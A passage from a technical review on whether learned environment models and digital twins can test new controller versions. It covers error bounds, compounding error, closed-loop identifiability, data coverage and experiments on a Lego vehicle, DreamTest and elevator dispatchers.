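√2 × √0.0001 / (1 − 0.99)² ≈ 141

but the value itself cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. The bound rules out nothing, although the model is very accurate: a divergence of 0.0001 means that it misplaces at most 0.7% of the probability at each step.

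Part of the excess comes from the proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, examine an older bound of the same kind, which gives 70 in this case because it assumes that rewards are never negative. They point out that it keeps adding newly misplaced probability at every step, until the total exceeds 100%. If δ is the largest share that the model misplaces in one step, and the rewards are known, their corrected bound is

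1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

With δ = 0.7%, this comes to 41. The bound holds for every controller, so it needs no term for the difference between π and π_D. But the limit on δ has to hold in every state, not just on average over the logs.

Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches this figure, so no proof can lower it without further assumptions. In a driving version of their example, the real vehicle stays in its lane forever and earns 1 at every step. In the model, it has a 0.7% chance per step of leaving the lane, after which it never returns and earns nothing. The simulated value is 59 instead of 100. The worst case is thus an error from which the loop cannot recover, unlike one that a controller corrects by steering back to the centre. Engineers can use this to decide which model errors to check first. Wrongly predicting whether a robot drops a cup matters more than misplacing the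 cup by a millimetre, since the controller can correct the second error but perhaps not the first.

The bound of Xu and colleagues also helps in choosing how long a simulated test should be. Halving the effective horizon cuts the one-step bound to a quarter, whereas a better model would need an ε_m 16 times smaller to achieve the same reduction. With an effective horizon of 10 steps, the model above has an error bound of 1.4 for a value of at most 10, which is tight enough to be informative.

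### Why the worst case may not happen

Xu and colleagues compared the two kinds of fitting on three simulated robots, with 20 trajectories for each model and an effective horizon of 1,000 steps. The models fitted by GAIL gave smaller errors in the test value on all three robots. They tested only the controller that had produced the trajectories, so the results support the difference in the model term but do not show what happens with a changed controller.

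The Lego vehicle results support the theory less, since GAIL was less accurate there than behaviour cloning with three logs. If adversarial training fails to converge, ε_m is not small, so the linear bound gives no useful guarantee.

In Shin and colleagues' longer runs, of 250 steps instead of 25, error did not build up with any of the three training algorithms, even behaviour cloning, for which the theory allows quadratic growth. This is probably because the controller turns by a fixed angle towards the border between the black and white halves of the lane, so both the real and the simulated vehicle weave across the border and neither strays far from it.

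Such a controller does not correct timing errors, though. If the simulated vehicle crosses the border a tenth of a second early, nothing delays its next crossing, and timing errors can add up as in the neutral loop. They would barely affect the eight measures of driving quality, because none of these measures when the vehicle overshoots. The result is good evidence that errors need not compound in a stable loop, but it does not show that the model would remain accurate with a controller that steers closer to the limit of stability.

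### Training a model on its own predictions

If the trouble is that the model never receives its own output during training, an obvious remedy is to supply it. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Robotic World Model*, describe the form of multi-step training that Singh tested. Their model starts from 32 recorded pairs of readings and actions and predicts N = 8 steps. Training minimises the average error over all of them,

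(1/N) Σ α^k · error(k), summed over k = 1, …, N

where α sets the relative weight of later steps. One-step training is the special case N = 1.

Training on longer rollouts reveals errors that are hard to detect in a single step. Suppose a deviation shrinks by 2% per step, but the model predicts that it grows by 2%. After one step, the prediction is off by 4% of the initial deviation, which sensor noise can easily mask. After eight steps, it is off by 32%.

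The multi-step version had lower prediction errors than the one-step version in every simulated task, from robot arms to walking robots. Li, Krause and Hutter also trained controllers in the model over runs of more than a hundred steps, and these controllers worked on two real robots. Singh's replication used only 0.13% as much data as the original. Four times as much training did not remove the multi-step version's advantage. After 368 steps, the one-step version's error was still 4.6 times that of the multi-step version on the two recordings Singh used for this check.

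Multi-step training does not make every model accurate. Singh also applied it to a feedforward network and a transformer. Their errors fell a great deal, but over 368 steps both were still less accurate than a constant prediction of the average state. A third type, the recurrent state-space model, failed in Singh's version, but Li, Krause and Hutter report that it did about as well as their own model. Singh's comparison is weak because he did not tune these networks and had only four test runs for them.

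Multi-step training can slightly reduce accuracy at the first step, so some developers combine it with one-step training. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) trains on a weighted sum of the one-step error and the error over a longer run.

Bardhan and colleagues apply the idea to an existing video model of a robot arm, which predicts five frames at a time for three cameras. One round of their additional training has four steps:

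1. Starting from one real observation, the model generates between zero and nine clips in a row, each based on its own earlier output.
2. From the resulting history, which already contains errors, it generates 16 alternative continuations.
3. The software scores each continuation by its similarity to the recorded video.
4. It adjusts the model towards the better continuations and away from the worse ones.

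Because the number of clips in step 1 varies, the model trains on both almost clean and badly damaged histories. In simulated runs of 11 seconds, the additional training reduced a measure of visual difference from the real video by 14% for the external cameras. The new model was better than the original in about 98% of paired comparisons. The output of both models still deteriorated as the runs went on, but the new model's output did so more slowly.

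Most of the benefit may come from the damaged histories rather than from the ranking of alternatives. Bardhan and colleagues also trained a version that received its own output as history but learned to reproduce the recorded frames instead of ranking alternatives. It scored nearly as well. Its visual difference for the external cameras was 0.119, against 0.116 with ranking, and the two versions scored the same for the camera on the robot's wrist.

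It is less clear whether better video makes test results more accurate. Over three tasks and three policies, the correlation between simulated and real results rose from 0.796 to 0.822. With only nine pairs of results, the 95% interval around 0.822 runs from about 0.35 to 0.96, so the increase could easily be due to chance. The mean maximum rank violation improved more, falling from 5.3 points to 0.6, but this result is based on the same three policies.

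Engineers can also limit compounding without retraining the model by running many short simulations, each starting from a recorded state. In the loop that enlarges deviations by 10% per step, stopping after 10 steps limits the gap to 1.6 cm instead of 116 cm. But a short run cannot show a failure that takes longer to develop. In the steering example, the faulty new version is still inside its lane after 10 steps, and every recorded starting point comes from a vehicle steered by an older version.

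## What must hold before a model can test a new controller version

Engineers save most when they can reuse a model fitted to old controller versions to test a new one. Held-out logs can confirm that the model is accurate for the old versions. To conclude that it is also accurate for the new one, an engineer needs four further premises:

1. The controller's code runs outside the model, so replacing the code changes a simulated run in the same way as a field test.
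2. The logs reveal what the actions do, as distinct from everything else that affects the next reading.
3. The new version stays within coverage, which means that the logs contain states and actions like those it will reach.
4. The environment, the hardware and the sensed variables are the same as in the logged tests.

A model can match every old log even if one of these premises is false, so each needs its own check.

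### Running the real controller code

In ENVI, the controller is a separate program, so an engineer can replace it without changing the model. The model in *DreamTest*, published in October 2026, imitates both the environment and the tested agent (a learned controller), and the agent itself never runs in the loop.

The model learns from the log of the agent's training. For every episode, this log contains the configuration, such as the shape of the road, along with the readings, the actions and the outcome. Given a new configuration, the model computes an initial internal state and then simulates the episode step by step. One part of the network predicts the agent's next action and another updates the internal state. Two more parts predict d_t, the probability that the episode ends at step t if it gets that far, and y_t, the probability that such an ending is a failure. The failure score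 of one simulated episode is

Σ (1 − d_1)(1 − d_2) … (1 − d_(t−1)) · d_t · y_t, summed over t

and the model averages this score over several episodes. A search algorithm then looks for configurations with high scores, and the real agent runs on 50 of them in a physics simulator.

The researchers compared this method with pass/fail predictors that use only the configuration and the outcome. They measured how well each predicted failures by the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of predicted failures that are real, and recall is the share of real failures that the method predicts. A random ranking's score is about equal to the failure rate.

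| | Parking a car | Humanoid robot | Driving by camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of the final agent | 1.4% | 6.6% | 12.8% |
| Precision–recall area, *DreamTest* | 0.120 | 0.198 | 0.422 |
| Precision–recall area, best predictor | 0.061 | 0.177 | 0.304 |
| New failures in 50 tests, *DreamTest* | 14.5 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| New failures in 50 tests, best competitor | 11.2 | 17.6 | 6.8 |

The gains in precision–recall area are 97%, 12% and 39%, and the gains in new failures are 29%, 22% and 79%. Both gains for the humanoid could be due to chance. Simulating the episode mattered most for the driving agent, where precision–recall area fell by more than half when the researchers predicted failure from the model's representation of the road alone.

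A model that contains a copy of the agent can be very good at finding that agent's failures, but it can't test a new version. If a developer changes how the driving agent approaches bends, the copy still steers as before and every failure score stays the same. The model would need new training data, and the three training logs each contain 5,000 to 12,000 episodes. Developers get such a log as a by-product when they train a new agent from scratch, but not when they change a single parameter.

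The model tolerates small differences between versions of the agent. Training logs record the agent at many stages, and when the researchers re-ran logged configurations with the final agent, 2.0%, 7.9% and 10.0% of the outcomes changed. The model still ranked the final agent's failures almost as well as the recorded ones. For the driving agent, the probability that a failing configuration scored higher than a passing one was 0.829 with the new outcomes and 0.830 with the old. But all these stages come from one training run, and the later ones probably resemble the final agent closely.

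Developers could run the real agent instead of the copy, which *DreamTest* leaves to future work. But the parts that predict endings and failures would have been trained on old agents' episodes, so developers would still need to check the other three premises.

### Separating the effect of actions from the controller's habits

Suppose the real environment is s′ = s + 0.5u, where s is the vehicle's deviation, u is the action and s′ is the next deviation. The logged controller always applies u = −0.6s. The logs therefore show only that

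s′ = s − 0.3s = 0.7s

As with the small test vehicle's log, many linear models s′ = αs + βu fit perfectly. Here, a model does so exactly when α − 0.6β = 0.7. One such model has α = 0.7 and β = 0, so the action has no effect in it.

A new controller version applies u = −5s. In the real environment, s′ = s − 2.5s = −1.5s, so every deviation changes sign and grows by 50% each step. The model with β = 0 predicts that deviations shrink by 30% each step, whatever the controller does.

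| Step | Real deviation | Deviation in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | −15 | 7 |
| 2 | 22.5 | 4.9 |
| 3 | −33.8 | 3.4 |

For a controller u = −ks, the true system multiplies the state s by 1 − 0.5k at each step. The factor predicted by any model that fits the logs is off by (k − 0.6)(0.5 − β). This error is zero for the logged controller, k = 0.6, and grows in proportion to the change in k from that value. With k = 0.7, the model with β = 0 predicts a factor of 0.7 instead of 0.65, a small error. With k = 5, it is off by 2.2.

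Logs from a second controller, u = −s, provide the other equation needed to find α and β. In these logs s′ = 0.5s, so α − β = 0.5. Subtracting this from α − 0.6β = 0.7 gives 0.4β = 0.2, hence β = 0.5 and α = 1. The model now correctly predicts the factor of −1.5 for the new version, although nobody has field-tested it.

Control engineers have studied this problem since the 1970s, because many logs come from machines running normally with a controller on. In *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* (1976), Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström work through nearly the same example and point out that knowing the controller's rule does not help. They prove that, for a linear environment with as many sensors as actuators, switching between two suitably different controllers is enough. With n_u actuators, n_y sensors and no other source of variation, the engineer needs at least 1 + n_u/n_y controllers,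 so a machine with two actuators and one sensor needs three. The engineer can instead add an independent varying signal to each actuator, which works with any number of controllers.

A single controller can also be enough if its rule is complicated compared with the environment. If the logged controller responds one step late, with u_t = −0.6s_(t−1), the action is no longer proportional to the current deviation and only one pair of α and β fits. But this works only if the engineer knows that the next deviation depends solely on the latest deviation and action. If the model also receives s_(t−1), it can compute the action from that reading, so many models fit again. Gustavsson and colleagues show that it is impossible to tell from the logs which of these models is right. An ENVI model receives ten past pairs of readings and actions, so it could easily have this problem if the controller follows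 a fixed rule.

Ordinary training can produce a model that reverses the effect of an action. In the example, gradient descent from α = β = 0 leads to the smallest coefficients that fit the logs, which are about α = 0.51 and β = −0.31. With these coefficients, the model predicts that steering towards the centre pushes the vehicle away from it.

*Adversarial Counterfactual Environment Model Learning* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2022) reports such a reversal in data from a food-delivery company. Staff tended to raise couriers' allowances when few couriers were available. A model fitted to these records predicted that higher allowances would reduce the supply of couriers, so an optimiser using it would have cancelled the allowances.

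The same thing happens with insulin. People with type 1 diabetes usually inject it at meals, in doses nearly proportional to the carbohydrate they eat, and the meal raises their blood glucose. Prendin, Pavan and colleagues (2023), in *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction*, fitted two neural networks to six weeks of one patient's data. One had an extra fixed layer that processed insulin and carbohydrate before they reached the network. Their typical errors over 30 minutes were almost equal, at 21.7 mg/dl with the layer and 21.4 mg/dl without it, but the network without the layer had learned that insulin raises glucose. The researchers then used each network to choose corrective doses for five periods after meals, and simulated the response with a model of the patient's physiology. The network without the layer recommended no corrective doses,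 and glucose stayed in the target range 60.9% of the time, compared with 80.7% for the other network. An engineer who compared only prediction errors would have chosen the wrong network. A simple check is to change the action in a recorded input and see whether the prediction moves in the right direction.

### How much variation the logs need

*Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) includes an added signal in its set-up for fitting neural networks and requires the loop to be stable during data collection.

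The size of the added signal determines how many readings the engineer needs. Suppose random disturbances with a standard deviation of 1 act on the vehicle in the example, and the added signal has a standard deviation of σ. After N steps, the standard error of β is about

1 / (σ√N)

With σ = 0.5 and 100 steps, the standard error of β is 0.2. The predicted factor for u = −5s then has a standard error of 4.4 × 0.2, or 0.88, so the engineer cannot tell whether the true factor is −1.5 or a harmless −0.7. With 2,000 steps, the standard error of the factor falls to 0.20 and the instability is clear. For a new version with k = 0.7, 100 steps are enough, because the uncertainty in β adds only 0.02. A large change to the controller therefore needs more varied logs than a small one.

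Chen and colleagues tested how much noise is needed in a set of simulated control tasks, on a scale where 1 covers every possible action. With noise of up to 0.05, almost all the standard methods learned a completely reversed effect. One of them, which gives more weight to rarely chosen actions, worked well with noise of 0.2 or more. Their own method, GALILEO, learned the right direction of the effect in every task. It trains the model adversarially and gives extra weight to recorded steps where the model's output looks unrealistic. However, its theory assumes that the logged controller has some chance of choosing any action in any state. If the logs contain no variation, as in the example, reweighting them cannot distinguish between two models that both fit perfectly.

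Random actions can make a field test less safe, but the engineer can add them while the controller is still running. Gustavsson and colleagues analysed a simple system whose output was allowed to vary only up to a fixed limit. The most informative experiment combined a controller that kept the variation as small as possible with a random signal that used the rest of the allowed variation. Alternating between two controllers was equally good, and an input chosen without feedback was generally worse. For a lane-keeping test, this suggests keeping the car closely on course and adding as much random steering as the lane width allows.

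Physical knowledge can replace some of the variation. If the engineer already knows that β = 0.5, the original logs give α = 0.7 + 0.3 = 1. *Data-Driven Output Feedback based Analysis and Control for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear System* (2026) makes the same point for linear systems in general, where the engineer need not vary inputs whose effect is known. But knowing only the form of the equations may not be enough. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) warns that physical constants an engineer could determine with the controller off may be impossible to determine with it on.

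### Staying within coverage

Even a model with the right α and β can be wrong for actions outside the range in the logs. At a deviation of 10, the new version commands an action of −50, but the two logged controllers never went beyond −10. If the motor can't exceed 12 in either direction, the first real step leads to 10 − 6 = 4, not the −15 the model predicts, and the vehicle ends up swinging between 3 and −3. The linear model predicts ever wider swings, so a test that relies on it would reject a version that might be acceptable.

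Coverage concerns how often the new version reaches each combination of state and action, compared with how often the logs contain it. Chen and colleagues write this as a ratio,

ω(s, a) = (frequency under the new version) / (frequency in the logs)

The model's average one-step error for the new version is its average error on the logs, with each recorded step weighted by ω, the ratio of how often such a step occurs in the new version's run to how often it occurs in the logs. For example, if sharp turns make up 1% of the logs and 20% of the new version's run, errors in sharp turns count 20 times as much. If the new version reaches situations that the logs don't contain, ω is infinite there and the error is unknown. This is also why the bound of Xu and colleagues contains a term for the difference between the controllers.

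In *Building surrogate models using trajectories of agents trained by Reinforcement Learning*, Cestero, Quartulli and Restelli (2025) measured how the choice of logged controllers affects a model's accuracy. They recorded simulated machines under three policies. The expert policy was good at its task, the random policy chose actions by chance, and the maximum-entropy policy had learned to spread its visits as widely as possible across the states. They fitted models to 100,000 samples and tested each model on data from all the policies and on states sampled directly from the whole range. The table shows the average R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the mean.

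| Training data | Pole on a cart | Car on a hill | Four-legged robot | Two-legged runner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Random | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Expert and random | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| All three | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

On both walking robots, the mixture of all three policies was best, and the mixture without the maximum-entropy policy was no better than random actions alone. More kinds of logs therefore help only if they add new states. The expert's logs gave a poor result with the pole because a good controller barely moves the cart, so a well-tuned product can produce the least useful logs for testing its successor.

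Sampling states evenly, without running any policy, gave the best results on the two simple machines but an R² below −1 on the walking robots. These robots have many joints, and most combinations of positions and speeds never occur when they move.

The averages include test data from the same policy that supplied the training data, so they overstate how well a model transfers to a new policy. They also cover only single steps, not whole runs. On real hardware, a policy that seeks out unusual states to widen coverage could cause damage. It is safer to log data from several controller versions that differ as much as safety permits.

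### Warning signs in a simulated run

The engineer can't know in advance where the new version will go in the real environment, but can check whether its simulated run leaves the logs. The simplest warning sign is the distance from each simulated pair (s, a) to the nearest logged pair (s_i, a_i):

min over i of √( ((s − s_i)/σ_s)² + ((a − a_i)/σ_a)² )

where σ_s and σ_a are the standard deviations of the logged states and actions. Held-out logs of the old versions show which distances are normal.

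The check must include the actions. In the worked example, running the new version in the model with β = 0 produces deviations of 10, 7 and 4.9, the same as in the original logs. The problem is visible only in the actions, which are −50 and −35 instead of the logged controller's −6 and −4.2.

A model can also make the problem harder to detect by predicting states that are too close to its training data. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) compared predicted and real runs after the same actions and found that the predicted runs moved away from the real ones and towards the training data. A short distance between the predicted states and the logs is therefore weaker evidence of where the real run would go than a long distance.

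Another warning sign is disagreement within an ensemble. For M networks with predictions f_1 to f_M and an average prediction of μ, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* defines it as

u(s, a) = (1/M) Σ ‖f_m(s, a) − μ(s, a)‖²

Low disagreement among the models in an ensemble does not rule out a shared mistake. In the worked example, every linear model whose coefficients start close to zero ends training with nearly the same wrong coefficients, so an ensemble of them would all predict that steering has the opposite of its true effect.

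Recent measurements suggest that disagreement predicts error best in the cases where the engineer least needs it. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* reports a rank correlation between disagreement and actual error of 0.678 when the actions came from the policy for the task, but only 0.027 when they were random. Combining disagreement with a score for closeness to the training data ranked the errors better than disagreement alone. For the walking robot, Singh compared disagreement with indicators that need less computation. At 100 steps, disagreement ranked errors better than how far ahead the prediction was, but at 368 steps it was not clearly better than the size of the predicted movement.

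*Learning from World Feedback* (2026) used learned models to plan the path of a simulated robot among obstacles. An ensemble of three networks had a 39% lower mean squared error than a single network, but the robot collided in 38% of episodes when it planned with the ensemble and in 14% when it planned with the single network. A model's average accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on the particular actions that a planner selects. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes how optimisation can favour actions that the model wrongly rates as good. Engineers who tune a new version in an environment model should therefore not rely on the same model to test it.

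An alarm from either warning sign is a good reason to run a field test, but a lack of alarms doesn't justify skipping one, particularly when the new version behaves very differently from the old ones.

### The same machine and the same sensors

Ghosh, Pant and colleagues (2019) state in *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control* that a model's state must include everything the controller needs. In their lane-keeping example, a controller without the vehicle's heading could not determine which way to steer. Suppose a new lane-keeping version reads the heading from a compass, while the old versions read only the distance from the lane centre. The model has never received a heading and cannot predict one, so the new code has no input to run on.

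The engineer could try to calculate the heading from successive distances, but the simulated run would then test the new version with a much noisier signal than a good compass provides. A vehicle that travels 1 cm between readings moves sideways by 1 cm times the sine of its heading. If each distance reading has an error of about 1 mm, the difference between two readings has an error of 1.4 mm, and the calculated heading is off by about 8°. A better solution is to mount the compass and run the old version again. The old code can ignore the compass readings as long as the log records them.

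Other changes are easier to miss because the code still runs. New tyres change the effect of steering. If the new version takes longer to compute each action, the motor receives its commands later, but the model has learned the old delay. If the new version acts 50 times a second instead of 20, each of the model's predictions still covers a twentieth of a second, which is now too long. When the test concerns only the steering code, the motor's firmware is part of the environment, so a firmware update changes the environment even though it may look like a change to the software.

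The engineer can check for such changes by repeating a few field tests with an old version. If the results no longer match the old logs, the environment has changed. This check does not detect changes that only the new version causes, such as longer computing time.

### Field tests and refitting where the new version goes

When a premise fails, the engineer can usually keep at least some of the old logs. A few well-chosen field tests may supply the missing data, and they need not involve the riskiest version. In the worked example, the engineer could tell from logs of the gentle controller u = −s that u = −5s was unstable. If the engineer suspects that the motor has a limit, raising k in small steps and refitting the model after each field test is safer than starting with k = 5.

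Ghosh and colleagues automated a related procedure. A computer designs a controller using a simple model, then searches a detailed simulator for counterexamples, which are runs that break a safety requirement. If it finds any, it refits the model to them, designs a new controller and searches again.

In the lane-keeping case, the car estimates its distance from the lane centre with a camera. The first model treated this estimate as exact, and the controller designed in it had weights of −0.5 on the heading and −0.8 on the distance. The search then found runs in which the car broke the requirement. In these runs, the camera's estimate was good near the centre but unreliable further out. After a few rounds, with data from only 11 counterexamples, the weights were −3.93 on the heading and −0.63 on the distance, and the search found no more violations. None of the failures had appeared in randomly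 generated tests, so random data would have done little to correct the model.

The second case was a car that brakes for traffic cones. Its first controller trusted the camera's distance estimate below 25 m. In the counterexamples, the camera reported cones within that range when they were much further away, and the car slowed so abruptly that the vehicle behind hit it. In a later round, the remaining failures occurred when a broken-down car was a similar colour to the cones. After 40 counterexamples, the controller trusted the estimate only below 16.5 m, and the search found no further failures.

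Ghosh and colleagues refitted only the model of the camera's errors, and an expert supplied the equations of motion. Their searches also ran in a simulator, where a failed attempt matters little. With a real vehicle, every attempt would be a field test, so the engineer has to choose a few. If the engineer field-tested only the runs that fail in the model, the tests would never reveal a version that passes in the model but fails on the road. Some field tests should therefore repeat simulated runs that the new version passed, starting with those furthest from the logs or with the most disagreement.

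## Experiments that tested new controller versions in reused models

An engineer can check directly whether a model is reusable by fitting it to data from old controller versions, running a new version in it, and comparing the results with field tests of that version. Shin and colleagues did this in their 2022 paper with five versions of the Lego vehicle's lane-keeping controller.

### Five versions of a lane-keeping controller

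The controller reads the brightness of the ground on a scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white). It turns the vehicle right by x degrees if the reading is above 50, turns it left by x degrees if the reading is below 50, and drives straight if the reading is exactly 50. The versions differ only in x, which is 10°, 20°, 30°, 40° or 50°.

Shin and colleagues ran 30 one-second field tests of each version to collect logs for fitting, and another 100 of each version for comparison. They then followed a development project through three stages:

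1. The 30° version is the only one, so they fitted a model to its logs and tested it in that model.
2. The 10° and 50° versions join it. They fitted a single model to logs of all three and tested each version in it.
3. The 20° and 40° versions are new. They tested both in the model from stage 2, which they had fitted without any logs of these two versions.

For each version, the researchers ran 100 simulated tests, each starting from the first ten recorded pairs of one of the 100 field tests. The tables show accuracy averaged over the eight measures of driving quality. The number of training logs appears to be the total for each model. If so, a stage 2 model with three logs had one second of driving from each version.

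| Algorithm | Training logs | 30°, model fitted to 30° only | 10°, shared model | 30°, shared model | 50°, shared model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random environment | – | 82.47% | 69.63% | 82.04% | 80.96% |
| Behaviour cloning | 3 | 97.53% | 95.77% | 97.74% | 97.80% |
| | 15 | 97.27% | 96.14% | 97.91% | 97.85% |
| | 30 | 97.49% | 97.17% | 98.15% | 97.71% |
| GAIL | 3 | 96.15% | 96.16% | 96.64% | 97.25% |
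| | 15 | 97.62% | 98.21% | 98.32% | 97.92% |
| | 30 | 97.83% | 98.52% | 98.59% | 98.80% |
| BCGAIL | 3 | 98.69% | 97.38% | 98.78% | 98.54% |
| | 15 | 99.20% | 96.95% | 99.20% | 99.24% |
| | 30 | 99.30% | 97.47% | 99.33% | 99.34% |

Sharing a model between three versions did not make it less accurate for the 30° version. With 30 logs, behaviour cloning and GAIL were 0.7 to 0.8 points more accurate than when all the logs came from the 30° version. This fits the argument that logs from several controllers help a model separate the effect of steering from patterns specific to one controller. However, differences of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance, since the random environment's score for the 30° version changed by 0.4 points between the two stages even though it uses no logs.

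The next table shows the results for the two unseen versions. The last column shows how much the fitted model closed the gap between the random environment and a perfect model, as a share of the whole gap.

| Algorithm | Training logs | 20° | 40° | Average | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random environment | – | 79.63% | 81.60% | 80.61% | 0% |
| Behaviour cloning | 3 | 97.09% | 97.79% | 97.44% | 87% |
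| | 15 | 96.62% | 98.18% | 97.40% | 87% |
| | 30 | 96.71% | 98.03% | 97.37% | 86% |
| GAIL | 3 | 97.03% | 96.85% | 96.94% | 84% |
| | 15 | 98.94% | 98.18% | 98.56% | 93% |
| | 30 | 99.21% | 98.73% | 98.97% | 95% |
| BCGAIL | 3 | 98.44% | 98.76% | 98.60% | 93% |
| | 15 | 97.47% | 99.32% | 98.40% | 92% |
| | 30 | 97.51% | 99.53% | 98.52% | 92% |

With three logs, BCGAIL reached an average accuracy of 98.6% on versions it had no logs of, compared with 80.6% for the random environment. GAIL, also with three logs, was less accurate than behaviour cloning on both new versions, although Shin and colleagues conclude that GAIL and BCGAIL outperform behaviour cloning on new versions in all cases.

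Giving BCGAIL 30 logs instead of three raised its accuracy for the 40° version but lowered it from 98.44% to 97.51% for the 20° version, increasing the error by 60%. Shin and colleagues do not explain the drop. With 30 logs, BCGAIL's error was about 2.5 points for the 10° and 20° versions and between 0.5 and 0.7 points for the three that turn more sharply. How gently a version steered therefore mattered more than whether the model had logs of it. Behaviour cloning was also least accurate on the two gentle versions, but GAIL was not, which suggests that the one-step training BCGAIL shares with behaviour cloning is responsible. Sharp turns change the next reading more than gentle ones do, so they may dominate the one-step error and leave the model less accurate for gentle steering.

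The extra logs also increased the amount of training. ENVI went through the logs 300 times and adjusted the model after each log, so it adjusted the model 9,000 times with 30 logs, compared with 900 times with three. The 2022 version of ENVI had no validation stage that could have selected an earlier copy of the model. The extra logs all came from the same three controller versions, so they contained no turns of 20° or 40°.

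### How demanding the test was

In each simulated run, the model had to predict only 15 steps, or 0.6 seconds of driving, because the first ten of the log's 25 pairs of readings and actions are real. Shin and colleagues give no accuracy figures for their longer runs.

The ten real pairs came from field tests of the version under test, so the model received ten examples of the 20° version's steering and the vehicle's response before it predicted anything for that version. Shin and colleagues point out that collecting these pairs takes only 0.4 seconds of driving, much less than a full field test. But an engineer who wants to test a version before it has controlled the vehicle would have to start the simulation from another version's readings, and the experiment does not show how well that works.

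A harder baseline than the random environment would be to guess that the 20° version's results lie halfway between those of the 10° and 30° versions. Shin and colleagues do not report the driving measures of individual versions, so readers cannot tell whether their model is more accurate than this guess. They had also collected 30 logs each of the 20° and 40° versions but report no models fitted to them. A comparison with such models would have shown how much accuracy is lost by reusing an old model.

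Shin and colleagues compared the versions to find the one that drives most smoothly along the lane centre. They do not report whether the same version did best in the simulated tests and the field tests, or whether any version would have passed in one and failed in the other. At an average accuracy of 98.6%, a single measure could be wrong by up to about 11% of its range, which is enough to reverse the ranking of two versions with similar results.

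### Versions inside and outside the logged range

In the 2022 experiment, each new version lay between two logged ones. Shin's thesis also covers versions further from the logs. In his field tests, the lane-keeping controller and the cruise controller each have five settings that differ in proportional gain, which determines how strongly the controller responds to the current error. For each controller, Shin fitted models to logs from every selection of one to four settings, then tested the remaining settings in them, giving 30 selections and 75 pairs of a selection and an unseen setting. ENVI generally had better imitation scores on the unseen settings than polynomial regression, a random forest or the random environment.

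Shin then looked for conditions under which a model works well for an unseen setting. Scores were better when more settings had been logged and when the tested setting was closer to a logged one. They were also significantly better when the tested setting lay between logged ones (interpolation) than when it lay outside their range (extrapolation). Shin describes this as a limitation of ENVI, whose models are reusable within the logged range but may be less accurate beyond it.

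The conditions change together, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributes. The table shows this for five evenly spaced settings, with distances measured in number of settings.

| Logged settings | Combinations with an unseen setting | Average distance to the nearest logged setting | Share that are interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2.0 | 0% |
| 2 | 30 | 1.4 | 33% |
| 3 | 20 | 1.1 | 50% |
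| 4 | 5 | 1.0 | 60% |

Models with four logged settings therefore have an advantage over models with one, even if the number of settings itself makes no difference. Likewise, the unseen settings inside the logged range are on average 1.04 settings from the nearest logged one, compared with 1.62 for those outside it. Shin reports no comparison that changes one condition and keeps the other two fixed.

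An engineer who can log three of the five settings doesn't have to choose between interpolating and staying close to a log, because logging settings 1, 3 and 5 leaves each of the others between two logged neighbours. Shin and colleagues used this selection in 2022, so their 98.6% comes from the most favourable choice of three versions. Logging only two settings forces a compromise. Settings 1 and 5 make every test an interpolation, but setting 3 is then two settings from the nearest log. If the engineer logs settings 2 and 4 instead, no setting is more than one away, but two of the three tests are extrapolations. The thesis does not state which choice is better.

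The thesis reports errors in millimetres only for controller versions that supplied logs. For unseen versions it gives imitation scores, which show that extrapolation is less accurate but not whether it is accurate enough for a safety test.

Shin's field tests show why engineers might need a model to extrapolate. In one series, the vehicle kept closest to the lane centre with a steering gain of 0.6 and did worse with lower and higher gains. An engineer who had tried only 0.4 and 0.6 would have seen an improvement and might have wrongly expected 0.8 to be better still. A model would be most useful for this test because the trend is misleading, but it would have to extrapolate, since 0.8 lies outside the logged range.

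The same field tests show that changing one controller can affect the test of another. A higher gain in the cruise controller generally made the vehicle swing further from side to side, even though the lane-keeping code was the same. A release that updates both controllers therefore also changes the environment in which the lane-keeping code is tested, as a firmware update would.

Shin and colleagues left the use of ENVI across successive controller versions to future work in their 2024 paper. Shin's publication list, as of 2025, includes no later experiment on this question.

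### Transfer between versions of elevator software

A model that is not accurate enough to test a new version unchanged may still reduce the amount of new data an engineer needs. Xu, Ali and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Uncertainty-aware transfer learning to evolve digital twins for industrial elevators*, using ten versions of a dispatcher from Orona, a Spanish elevator company. A dispatcher is the software that decides which elevator answers each call. They trained neural networks to predict how long passengers wait, and transferred what a network had learned in one scenario to another. This reduced the mean squared error by 13.1% on average. Taking the uncertainty of the predictions into account reduced the error by a further 2.7%.

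A follow-up covers 31 dispatcher versions in two kinds of traffic, the morning rush hour and the lunch hour. In it, Xu, Ali and colleagues (2023), in *Pretrain, Prompt, and Transfer*, train two networks side by side, a source network for the old system and a target network for the new one. They first train both on pairs of other datasets, with a penalty that keeps their internal representations similar. They then adapt the target network to data from the new system in the following steps:

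1. The target network receives a sequence of recent passengers with the latest waiting time missing. The previous waiting time is the true one from the new system.
2. It receives the same sequence again, but with the source network's prediction in place of the previous waiting time.
3. The software adjusts the network to reduce (τ − τ₊)² − (τ − τ₋)², where τ is the true latest waiting time, τ₊ the network's answer in step 1 and τ₋ its answer in step 2.

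The second term has a minus sign, so training favours a network that is accurate on data from the new system and inaccurate on the old system's version of events. This is meant to make the network learn how the two systems differ.

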